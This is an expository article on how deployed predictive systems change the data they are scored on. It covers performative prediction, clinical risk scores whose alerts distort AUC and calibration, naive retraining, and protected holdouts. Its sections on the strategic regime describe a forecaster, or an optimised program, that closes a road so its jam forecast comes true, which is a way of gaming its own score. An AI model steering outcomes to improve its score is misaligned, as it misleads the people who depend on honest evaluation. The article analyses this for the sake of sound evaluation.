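# Endogenous Observations in AI Evaluation: When a System's Actions Change the Data It Is Scored On

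## The assumption that outcomes do not depend on the system, and three settings

Evaluating a machine learning system means measuring how well it does its job, usually by comparing its outputs with what happened afterward. An endogenous observation is a data point in that comparison that the system helped to cause. For example, a shop's forecasting software warns that a product will run out, the shop restocks early, and the sales figures stay flat. Someone reading those figures later may conclude that demand was stable and the warning was wrong. Similarly, a hospital alert that brings a nurse to the bedside in time can be recorded as a false alarm. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026) use both cases in *When Prediction Shapes the Future* to argue that data collected after a forecaster is deployed can look the same whether the process was naturally stable or was volatile and somebody stabilized it.

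How much this distorts a score depends on how the system affects the outcomes, which varies widely between settings.

### How a system ordinarily gets its score

An evaluator usually waits for the outcomes of a system's predictions or actions, gives each case a loss, which is a number that grows with the size of the mistake, and takes the average loss as the system's score. A common loss for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast of rain gets a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they believe.

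In symbols, let z be one case, made up of features x (what the system sees) and an outcome y. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and ℓ(θ; z) for its loss on that case. The cases come from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each kind of case. Then

Risk(θ, D) = E_{z∼D}[ℓ(θ; z)]

is the expected loss over D, and the average over a set of test cases is an estimate of it.

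The unstated assumption is that D does not depend on θ. If so, replacing one model with another leaves D unchanged, and an evaluator can run both on the same cases and attribute the difference in their scores to skill. Xie and colleagues point out that this assumption is causal rather than statistical. A good forecast should correlate with its target without affecting it.

Work on scoring rules usually assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote McCarthy, who explicitly assumed in 1956 that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern had argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it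 described, and he thought this distinguished forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount his argument and add that machine learning developed without it, assuming that predictions cannot affect the process that generates the data.

### Rain, a traffic jam and a closed road

The three settings differ in whether the system's output affects the outcome and whether anyone chooses actions because of the score. A single task, giving a probability for some event tomorrow evening, can illustrate all three.

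The first setting is the exogenous regime, in which the outcome does not depend on what the system predicts or does, so the ordinary score measures what it appears to measure. Rain is an example, since a forecast may lead people to carry umbrellas but does not change whether it rains. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes weather prediction as a field where feedback loops are less common than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis. Whether the regime applies depends on the outcome as well as the system. A rain forecast is exogenous with respect to rain but not with respect to umbrella sales.

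In the performative regime, the system's output changes the outcome, though nobody acts in order to change the score. Suppose the event is now a jam on the main road, which has a 90% chance if nobody hears a forecast. The forecaster publishes 90%, many drivers take another route to get home sooner, and the chance falls to 30%. The forecast would have had an expected Brier loss of 0.09 if it had stayed private. Once published, it has an expected loss of 0.57, although the forecaster knows just as much about traffic. Grunberg and Modigliani made this distinction in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which do. The effect can also improve the system's score. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

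On a real road, nobody can compare 0.09 with 0.57, because only one of the two evenings happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built on a simulated world, makes such comparisons possible by copying a saved game at the moment of the forecast, applying an intervention to the copy and running the altered world forward. Each branch then has its own true answer, which is usually impossible in benchmarks built on real events.

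In the last setting, the forecaster has a barrier that she can use to close the parallel road, which pushes all the traffic onto the main one. On an evening when a jam has a 50% chance if she leaves the road open, the honest forecast is 50% and the expected loss is 0.25. If she instead closes the road and forecasts a jam with certainty, she loses nothing. Her forecast will be correct every time she does this, but it requires no knowledge of traffic beyond the effect of closing the road. This is the strategic regime, in which some party chooses actions for their effect on the score or on the decision that follows from it. The Brier score does not prevent this, because a proper scoring rule favours honest reports only as long as the forecaster cannot affect the event. Boeken and colleagues prove the more general result that when forecasts influence outcomes, classical proper scoring rules generally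 fail to draw out correct forecasts, even in cases where a correct forecast exists.

The strategic regime has two forms. In the first, other people respond to the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), mentions loan applicants who rearrange their finances to suit a credit model, and a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success uses the number of books at home. It contrasts these with a navigation service whose fastest route clogs because drivers follow the advice, without any manipulation. In the second form, the system acts on its own scoring, as the forecaster with the barrier does.

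In the loan example, an applicant may change only the features the model receives, while the chance of repayment stays the same. Fybish and Susnjak note that work on such applicants usually assumes this. "Outcome" in the first question therefore has to cover the whole scored case, including its features, or the question would leave out much of the strategic regime.

### The distribution map and performative risk

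Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the missing dependence into the formula. In place of the fixed D they use a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that results when somebody deploys the model with parameters θ. Performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(θ; z)].

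The symbol θ now appears twice, once in describing how well the model predicts and once in describing the world after the model's release. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as a causal intervention, like giving a patient a drug, in which the prediction becomes one of the causes of the outcome.

The map D(θ) can also describe how strongly the distribution depends on the parameters. It is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some amount shifts the distribution by at most ε times that amount, measured by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how much probability must move, and how far). The exogenous regime is the case ε = 0.

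When ε is small the ordinary score may still be good enough. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, a theoretical paper on forecasting in markets where forecasts turn into trades, works out when. He calls the loss on passively observed data historical risk, the loss in actual use deployment risk, and the difference between them the feedback gap, Γ. For a forecast one step ahead, made from the observed history H,

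|Γ| ≤ L · E[κ(H) · ‖π(H)‖],

where L is how steeply the loss changes with the outcome, κ is how far the outcome moves per unit of action, and ‖π‖ is the size of the action. A very complicated model that trades tiny sums can therefore rely on historical tests, and a crude one that controls a large share of the market can't. Complexity is beside the point.

κ is hard to obtain. Schmitt describes a simple linear market where the next price change is a baseline plus β times the model's action plus noise. In records from before deployment, the action was always zero, so every value of β fits them equally well, even though each implies a different deployment risk. Such records cannot confirm that D is fixed, however many there are. An evaluator needs some other reason to believe that it is, such as knowledge of what causes rain.

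### Strategy without a mind

Strategic behavior requires only that some process select actions for their effect on the score or the decision. Planning and training both do this, and neither implies anything about consciousness.

Suppose a program forecasts traffic jams and also controls the barrier on the parallel road, and engineers try thousands of variants and keep those that score best. Variants that happen to close that road after forecasting a jam will survive because the closures raise their scores. This can happen even if the program contains no representation of the score and the engineers do not know they are selecting for this behavior.

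Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a decomposition that makes this precise. Let φ be the model whose deployment produced the current data. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

They call it learning when a system reduces the first term, and steering when it uses the second to make the data easier to predict. On the evening when a jam is as likely as not, forecasting a certain jam has an expected loss of 0.5 on undisturbed traffic, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast. Closing the road makes the second term −0.5, which brings the total to zero. An optimiser that receives only the total will therefore prefer closing the road to forecasting honestly.

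An optimiser that works on a frozen dataset is never exposed to the second term, so it cannot select for it. The model it produces may still shift the data once people use it, but that effect is accidental, so the setting is performative. The difference between the performative and strategic settings therefore depends on how the system came to act as it does, and outcome data alone may not show which setting applies. For example, the data would show the same jam if a traffic officer read the forecast and closed the same road to keep it clear for ambulances.

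### Drift and leaked test data

Two more familiar faults also spoil scores, and people easily confuse them with endogeneity.

Exogenous drift is change in the data over time that the system did not cause. Fybish and Susnjak give the ageing of a hospital's population as an example, and contrast it with a triage system (one that helps decide who gets care first) that changes which patients turn up. In road traffic data, a new housing estate would cause drift. The basic version of the distribution map leaves drift out because D(θ) depends only on the model and not on time, so the same model always meets the same distribution. Real deployments tend to have both drift and changes caused by the system, so a rise in error after launch isn't enough to identify the cause. Fresh data deal with drift until the next change, but fresh data gathered under a performative model already reflect its influence,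 and a retrained model may shift them again.

The other fault is leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the learner before the test and inflates the score. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a small instance from an audio project. Each row of data held a pair of performances, and no row appeared in both training and test. But performance A could be paired with B in training and with C in the test, so the model had already trained on half of the test case. A properly built hidden test set, which is evaluation data the learner never sees, guards against this.

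Testing a system on future events prevents leakage, in which information from the test reaches the system, but it does not prevent endogeneity, in which the system influences the test. For example, tomorrow's traffic jam cannot leak into anyone's training data because it hasn't happened yet, but a forecaster with a barrier can still cause it.

### Working labels and established names

The names of the three regimes and the term "endogenous observation" are working labels, and the established terms draw different distinctions. Performative prediction is the standard name for everything a distribution map can describe. It formally includes strategic classification, the standard name for people adjusting their features to get a better decision. Outcome performativity is a narrower term for when a prediction changes the outcome of the person or case it concerns. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026)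 traces this term to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues and to Kim and Perdomo. Fybish and Susnjak, for example, already use "exogenous" and "endogenous" to describe shifts in data.

*Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (R. S. Kim, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that infer people's mental states. It uses the term "post-deployment criterion endogeneity", the nearest match for "endogenous observation". For example, a system infers that a person is anxious and changes its questions in response, and the person's later self-report moves towards the inference. The system may have detected the anxiety, influenced the person, or both. The essay is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment on this point.

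Three more labels concern remedies. Grounding means tying a system's beliefs or scores to evidence that the system did not produce. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses the word in much this sense, and notes that a program that learns a game by playing against itself still has a kind of grounding, because the rules and the end of the game come from outside the program.

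An intervention ledger is a record, made at the time, of what the system output, to whom and with what probability, and what people or machines did as a result. Practitioners call the recorded probability of the action the system took a logged propensity. Xie and colleagues propose a similar record, "closed-loop provenance", which stores the model version, forecast, policy, action, circumstances and outcome but has no separate field for the probability.

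A protected holdout is a set of cases that the system cannot influence, so their outcomes show what happens without it. The established terms are holdout set and, in trials, control group. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that the control group of a randomised trial allows an unbiased evaluation of a model, but using it alone ignores the data from everyone who received the intervention. The word "holdout" can be confusing because it also refers to the hidden test set, which keeps data from a learner rather than keeping the learner's influence away from people.

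### The case against the exogenous premise

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that mainstream AI development rests on the exogenous premise from end to end. Theirs is a position paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Developers train models on static collections of text, refine them against a frozen reward model (a program that stands in for human judgement), and then measure progress on fixed test suites. None of these responds to the system. The paper finds three unstated assumptions in this way of working:

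- the process that generates the data is independent of what the system learns to do;
- the data in deployment resemble the data in training and testing;
- other agents are part of the scenery, to predict and exploit, and do not respond with strategies of their own.

A learning problem has endogenous non-stationarity when other agents adapt to a deployed policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) and their adaptations change the reward signal or how the world moves from one state to the next. The train-test-deploy gap is the systematic difference between a policy's performance on exogenous historical data and its performance on the data that arise in response to its deployment. This gap is closely related to Schmitt's feedback gap but more general.

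The definitions do not correspond one-to-one with the three regimes. Endogenous non-stationarity covers both performative and strategic cases, because drivers who leave a congested road and applicants who make their finances look better both count as adapting agents. The forecaster who closes the road with a barrier fits less well, because the closure is her own act and only the drivers' detour is a response. Exogenous drift also makes later performance differ from historical performance, so anyone measuring the gap would first have to remove its effect.

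Trivedi and colleagues do not measure it. They imagine an evening in 2027 when rival booking agents fill San Francisco's restaurants with phantom reservations, and they cite documented cases such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating. They also claim that a more capable system, by exploiting historical patterns harder, gives others more reason to adapt and so destroys those patterns faster. That seems plausible for markets, but it is a conjecture as a general law.

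They propose replacing it with what they call dynamic evaluation, in which the other parties in the test adapt to the policy under test, so the test distribution depends on that policy. In many current tests, the other parties follow a script instead. They say no existing method meets all their conditions, which are that the adaptation is strategic rather than random, that the designers state which equilibrium (a settled pattern of mutual responses) the test is meant to measure, and that scores are comparable across runs.

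Trivedi and colleagues expect methods built on the exogenous premise to remain effective in narrow domains. They criticize the use of these methods in social settings, where people, institutions and other systems respond to what the system does. They also allow that for weakly capable systems the responses may be small and the gap may stay within bounds. These exceptions cover much ordinary testing. For example, a fixed set of arithmetic problems has the same answers whichever model takes the test, so, leakage aside, a model's score on them is as sound as a score for forecasting rain.

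## Clinical risk scores that change treatment

A clinical risk score is a formula or program that estimates a patient's chance of an event, such as a heart attack or septic shock, within a given time. Hospitals usually set a threshold above which the doctor prescribes a drug, orders a scan or moves the patient to intensive care. The score is in the performative regime because doctors act to help the patient, not to change the score.

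Acting on a risk score can make a model look worse or better than it is. Fybish and Susnjak contrast a readmission model with a mortality model. The readmission model's high-risk predictions trigger follow-up care that keeps people out of hospital, so once in use it looks worse than it is. The mortality model's predictions of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so it looks better than it is.

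### A flag that prevents what it predicts

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have a 40% risk of some event and half have a 10% risk, and a model correctly flags the higher-risk half. If nobody acts on the flag, about 200 flagged and 50 unflagged patients have the event. If doctors instead treat every flagged patient, and the treatment cuts their risk from 40% to 12%, only about 60 flagged patients have the event. The total falls from 250 to 110, so the flag and the treatment together prevent about 140 events.

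Evaluators often judge a risk score by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity (the share of patients with the event who were flagged) and specificity (the share of patients without the event who weren't).

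| | Nobody acts on the flag | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 500 flagged | 200 | 60 |
| Events among the 500 unflagged | 50 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 200/250 = 0.80 | 60/110 = 0.55 |
| Specificity | 450/750 = 0.60 | 450/890 = 0.51 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The flag marks the same people as before and is just as informative about who is in danger without treatment. An evaluator who saw only the 0.53 would conclude that the flag was barely better than chance.

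AUC measures only ranking, which statisticians call discrimination. The other common check is calibration, which means that about 40% of patients given a 40% risk should have the event. Calibration also fails here, because only 12% of those patients now have it. But the Brier score improves from 0.165 to 0.137, because rarer events are easier to forecast. None of these measures includes the 140 prevented events.

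Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced the same decline with a published model that runs on electronic health records. Where the model raised an alert and the record showed no treatment, they changed the record to "treated" with some probability. If a patient whose record they changed had the bad outcome, they erased it with a second probability, representing how well the treatment worked. The AUC dropped substantially as the two probabilities approached 1, although the model never changed. In further simulations on artificial data, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate caused errors of about 40% in the observed sensitivity and about 65% in the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the event), relative to their true values. These figures depend on how the simulated doctors behave,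 so they show that the bias can be large but don't measure it in any particular hospital.

### Retraining on treated patients

A hospital that sees its score's accuracy fall may well retrain the model on the latest data. In the example, the new model assigns the formerly flagged patients a 12% risk. If the hospital flags anyone above 20%, the new model flags nobody, the treatment stops, and events return to 250. The data from that period show a 40% risk again, so the next model flags these patients again and events fall back to 110. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, with an average of 180 events per period, compared with 110 under steady treatment.

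Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating. Write ρ₀(X) for the first score, computed from a patient's features X. It estimates E[Y | X], the probability of the event Y for a patient like that. Its replacement, fitted after deployment, estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))],

where "do" stands for computing the old score and giving it to the doctors. The new score is therefore correct only as long as the doctors still have the old one, and the hospital has just removed it. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. High risk in an unvaccinated population motivates a campaign, the campaign lowers the risk, and a naive reading of the later figures suggests that people no longer need the vaccine.

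Their main theorem describes what happens when a hospital retrains the score repeatedly. Let h(ρ) be the risk that results when doctors see the score ρ. Each retraining replaces ρ with h(ρ). Higher scores bring more treatment, so h slopes downward, and retraining leaves exactly one score z₀ unchanged, with h(z₀) = z₀. If the slope at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the successive scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at z₀. If doctors' treatment decisions depend weakly enough on the score, the scores converge to z₀.

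Convergence is not necessarily good for patients. Suppose doctors replace the cutoff with a rule that treats a share of high-risk patients in proportion to the score, from none at 0 to all at 40%. The resulting risk is h(ρ) = 0.40 − 0.7ρ. With repeated retraining, the score goes from 40% to 12%, 32%, 18% and 27%, and eventually settles near 24%. There it matches the risk that results from its own use, so it is perfectly calibrated and further retraining doesn't change it. But doctors now treat only about 59% of the high-risk group, and about 118 of these 500 patients have the event, compared with 60 if all were treated.

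Better modelling does not solve this problem. Liley and colleagues prove by counterexample that a procedure that fits the data more accurately at each update can still perform worse in use. A good first score also makes it harder to build an accurate successor, because the more useful the first score is, the further it moves outcomes from the untreated risk.

Hospitals can't leave a score unchanged either, because patients and medical practice change for other reasons. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical guide for laboratories, cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields. The guide recommends retraining only after an investigation has found the cause of a shift. This is sensible, but hospitals often can't identify the cause from data collected after deployment. A 12% event rate among treated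 patients could mean that the treatment worked on people at 40% risk, or that the population had become healthier and the treatment did nothing.

### Scores that bring about a bad outcome

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because a patient is predicted to do badly, for example when a machine is scarce or when side effects seem pointless for someone who will probably die anyway. In a variant of the example, the hospital used to treat all 1,000 patients. With treatment, the high-risk half has a 12% risk and the other half 5%, which gives 85 events. The hospital then reserves treatment for patients with a good outlook, withdrawing it from everyone the model flags. Risk in the flagged group rises to 40% and total events rise to 225, while the flag's AUC improves from 0.61 to 0.75.

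van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than it did under the old policy. Their illustration is a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model of six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and keeps the therapy for those whom the model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from exactly the people it helped. They die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates them better than before.

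The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an unchanged mix of patients, where the old policy treated either everyone or no one and the new policy treats one of the two groups. If treatment never reduces anyone's chance of a good outcome and doctors give it to those with the better outlook, the model will be self-fulfilling. It is harmful exactly when the new policy takes treatment away from a group that benefited or gives it to a group it hurts. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a strong validation study does not protect against harm.

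Since only one group's treatment changes in this setting, a rise in AUC means either that the patients with a good outlook did even better or that the others did even worse. Which of these happened depends on the old policy and on who now gets treatment:

| New policy treats | Old policy treated | If AUC rises, deployment was | If AUC falls, deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
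| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a bad outlook | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a bad outlook | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The flag that prevented the event in 140 patients belongs in the table's bottom row, where AUC falls, and the policy of withdrawing treatment belongs in the top row, where AUC rises. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for checking afterward whether a score did harm, not for approving new ones. It applies only to hospitals that treat everybody or nobody, which real hospitals seldom do.

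They also prove a theorem about models that are calibrated on historical data. If the hospital starts treating some patients differently because of such a model, the model can remain calibrated only if the change in treatment has no effect on those patients. A score that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not helped patients. The earlier example of a score that settled at 24% does not contradict this, because that score was never calibrated on untreated patients.

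Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for many combinations of risk and treatment effect to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under extreme assumptions. They kept only combinations where the treatment helped on average, as regulators normally require. Harmful self-fulfilling models still appeared at moderate treatment effects, in some cases with AUC rising by more than 0.1. The calculations used no patient data, so they don't show how common such models are in practice.

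Retraining makes this failure worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a score used to decide who receives ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The score predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients above 10%. The excluded patients die. A model retrained on their records predicts a 0% chance of survival, and if ECMO technology improves, nobody finds out that it could now save similar patients.

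One of the two kinds of error is easier to catch than the other. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model from a 1990s Pittsburgh study that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to send these patients home, many would have become gravely ill, and the unexpected deaths among "low-risk" patients would have alerted the staff. Staff expect deaths among patients with a high predicted risk, so those deaths would not alert them to an error.

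A prediction that leads doctors to withhold treatment interferes with learning even when the treatment would have failed. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome to match the prediction, from "operative" ones, which change only how the predicted outcome comes about. In an operative case, a patient who would have died despite treatment dies after it is withdrawn. The prediction did not harm that patient, but the record looks the same as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved.

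### What is known from deployed scores

Much less evidence comes from scores in actual use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects results for early-warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some of these systems increased treatment, and mortality was lower after one of them was introduced. But an independent validation from 2021 found that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

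van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest a second look at results of this kind, because a low score after deployment can come from a poor model or from a useful one whose alerts prevented the event. For the Epic model the first explanation seems at least as likely. A miss is a patient who developed sepsis without an alert, and successful treatment of alerted patients doesn't create any misses. It does raise the share of cases missed, by removing cases that the model had caught. In the 1,000-patient example the flag misses 50 events both before and after deployment, but these make up 20% of all events before and 45% after. The validation figures alone can't settle how much of the 67% arose this way.

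The mortality result has the reverse weakness, because a comparison of the months before and after a launch also reflects new drugs, staffing changes and seasonal infections. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend isolating the score's effect with cluster-randomised trials. In these trials, wards, hospitals or doctors are randomly assigned to get the score or not, and researchers compare patients' outcomes rather than the score's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues concede that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

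### How a protected holdout works

A trial can show whether a score helps, but a hospital that intends to retrain needs untouched outcomes again at every update. Liley and colleagues briefly proposed keeping a holdout set for this purpose, and Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, developed the idea into a procedure:

1. Shortly before a planned update, the hospital draws patients at random from everyone the score would normally cover. Drawing them late in the period keeps their data fresh.
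2. Doctors get no score for these patients and treat them according to best practice without it. The patients lose the score, but not their access to treatment.
3. The hospital records what happens to them. Their outcomes estimate f, the risk under ordinary care without the score, while the outcomes of all other patients reflect g, the risk when doctors use it.
4. Analysts fit the new model to the holdout patients only. The hospital uses the new model for the next period and draws a fresh holdout before the update after that.

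Analysts can also test the old score fairly on the same patients by computing it once the outcomes are known, when it can no longer influence anyone's care. In the example, this would give an AUC of about 0.70, apart from sampling error.

Random selection matters because doctors' treatment decisions can bias the sample. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient to use patients who got a high score but whom doctors decided not to treat. Doctors may have skipped these patients because they looked well, so their outcomes would understate the risk for all high-scoring patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Such patients are informative but present a similar problem, because a doctor who overrides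 a score has probably seen some reason for hope.

In the 1,000-patient example, if the hospital leaves 100 randomly chosen patients unscored, about 50 will be high-risk and 50 low-risk. The low-risk patients are unaffected, since they would not have been flagged anyway. Among the 50 high-risk patients, the expected number of events rises from 6 to 20. That is about 14 extra events, compared with 140 in the next period under naive retraining. The holdout lets the hospital estimate the 40% risk with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 26% and 54%. That is imprecise, but the hospital only needs to know whether the risk is above its 20% threshold, and the chance that 20% or fewer of the 50 patients would have an event is well under 1%.

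The example assumes that doctors treat unscored patients as they did before the score existed. But doctors may learn which patients the score tends to flag and treat similar ones without being told to. The holdout would then measure risk under the changed care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues regard a lasting change like this as another form of drift, and suggest that separate groups of doctors could treat scored and unscored patients where this is ethical.

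### How large the holdout should be

A larger holdout makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this as a cost function. Let N be the number of patients, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost of a patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost of a patient whose doctor uses a score trained on n holdout patients. Cost can be anything the hospital wants to minimise, such as the number of events. The total is

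ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

An optimal size exists if three things hold besides k₁ not depending on n: more data make the score more useful, each additional patient helps less than the one before, and a score trained on enough data beats ordinary care. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n)(N − n).

The left side is what one more unscored patient loses. The right side is the small improvement from that patient's data, multiplied by the number of people who will benefit.

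Suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, so that the cost of an imperfect score shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The optimal holdout size is then n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)). Quadrupling the number of patients only doubles the optimal holdout size, so the holdout is a tiny fraction of a large enough population.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that doctors can help prevent with aspirin. They assume about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, and that aspirin is given to the 10% of women with the highest scores and lowers their risk to about 63% of its previous level. Their first algorithm gives an optimal holdout of 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second algorithm, which assumes less about the shape of k₂, gives 13,313. The expected number of cases is 8,172 under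 the first answer and 8,164 under the second, so changing the holdout by a few thousand women makes little difference near the optimum. Making the holdout too small is riskier than making it too large, because the expected number of cases can rise steeply as the holdout shrinks. The original patient data were not public, and the learning curve behind these numbers comes from synthetic data.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare strategies over the long run, measuring each against a hypothetical score that always gives the true risk. If the risk keeps drifting and the loss from a score grows with its squared error, the excess loss from never updating or updating naively grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, N. With a holdout and suitably frequent updates, it grows only as N^(2/3), so the excess per patient shrinks toward zero in large populations. The excess loss also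 grows at least in proportion to N for any other strategy whose estimates of the untreated risk stay somewhat wrong however much data it has. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue, without proving it in general, that careful causal modelling must be one of those strategies. They reason that medical decisions are too nuanced, and records of them too incomplete, for analysts to reconstruct what the score caused.

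### Is it acceptable to withhold a useful score?

The patients who have the 14 extra events are harmed so that later patients can have a better score. Random selection spreads the risk fairly beforehand, but it does little for a patient who then has a preventable stroke. Ansari and colleagues point out that a permanent holdout amounts to a randomised trial that never ends, and that it becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on the score as part of the standard of care.

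Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives harm more people. A holdout confines the harm from missing information to a small group, whereas an outdated or naively retrained score gives wrong estimates to everyone. They accept that this argument doesn't hold if it is intolerable for even one patient to go without a score, because k₁ is then in effect infinite and the hospital must use a worse model. A holdout is easier to justify for milder conditions that doctors usually recognise without a score, such as tooth decay.

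The objection also depends on the score being helpful. In the example where the hospital withdraws treatment from flagged patients, 50 unscored high-risk patients would keep their treatment and have 6 events instead of 20. Hospitals often don't know in advance whether a score will help or harm, and until a trial has shown a benefit, they have little reason to think that unscored patients are worse off. The ethical difficulty is greatest when a score has already been shown to help and now needs an update.

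A staggered rollout avoids much of this problem at the start. Hospitals in a network receive the score on different dates, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. No hospital goes without the score permanently, and few networks could install it everywhere on one day. Analysts have to allow for changes over time, since the early months contain more unscored patients than the late ones. A bigger limitation is that the comparison group disappears when the last hospital joins, so the rollout can show whether the first version works but can't supply data unaffected by the score for an update five years later.

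Alternatively, the hospital could randomise treatment only near the decision threshold. If it normally treats patients scored above 20%, it could randomise those scored between, say, 17% and 23%. At a sensibly chosen threshold, the benefits and harms of treatment roughly balance, so these patients lose little either way. The hospital should record each patient's chance of treatment so that analysts can weight the results. It would then learn whether the threshold is in the right place and how well the treatment works for patients near it. In the 1,000-patient example, everyone is at 10% or 40%, so nobody would be randomised, and the hospital would learn nothing about the group whose risk naive retraining gets wrong.

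Causal modelling withholds nothing and tries to calculate what would have happened without the score. Ansari and colleagues start from the score's effect on the overall event rate, CE(M). They estimate it as the effect of treatment on the patients treated after deployment, times the share treated, minus the same product from before deployment. In the example that is −0.28 × 0.5 − 0, or −0.14. The corrected positive predictive value is

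P(event | flag) − CE(M)/P(flag) = 0.12 + 0.14/0.5 = 0.40,

which is the untreated risk. Similar formulas return the sensitivity of 0.80 and the specificity of 0.60, and therefore the AUC of 0.70. In their simulations the corrected values closely tracked the true ones.

However, any error in the assumed treatment effect carries over directly into the estimate of untreated risk. If analysts assumed that treatment lowered risk by 20 points instead of 28, they would estimate the untreated risk at 32%. To estimate the effect from ordinary records, analysts must have measured everything that influences both the decision to treat and the outcome, and they cannot confirm this from the data. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that alerts are the only model output doctors respond to.

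Balcarcel and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, called prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model could show that patients with fast-growing tumours have the most to gain, which a single survival estimate does not show. This approach needs data from large randomised trials or, failing that, the same assumption that nothing important went unmeasured.

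Neither method works well when doctors follow the score closely. If the hospital treats every flagged patient, its new records contain no untreated high-risk patients, and statistical adjustment can't replace the missing data. The hospital then has to estimate the effect of treatment from an earlier trial or from records made before the score was deployed. Ansari and colleagues consider this acceptable because the effect of a treatment often stays the same for years. If the effect changes, for instance because bacteria have become resistant to a drug, the hospital would again have to leave some patients unscored.

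## Recommendation and search systems that choose what is seen

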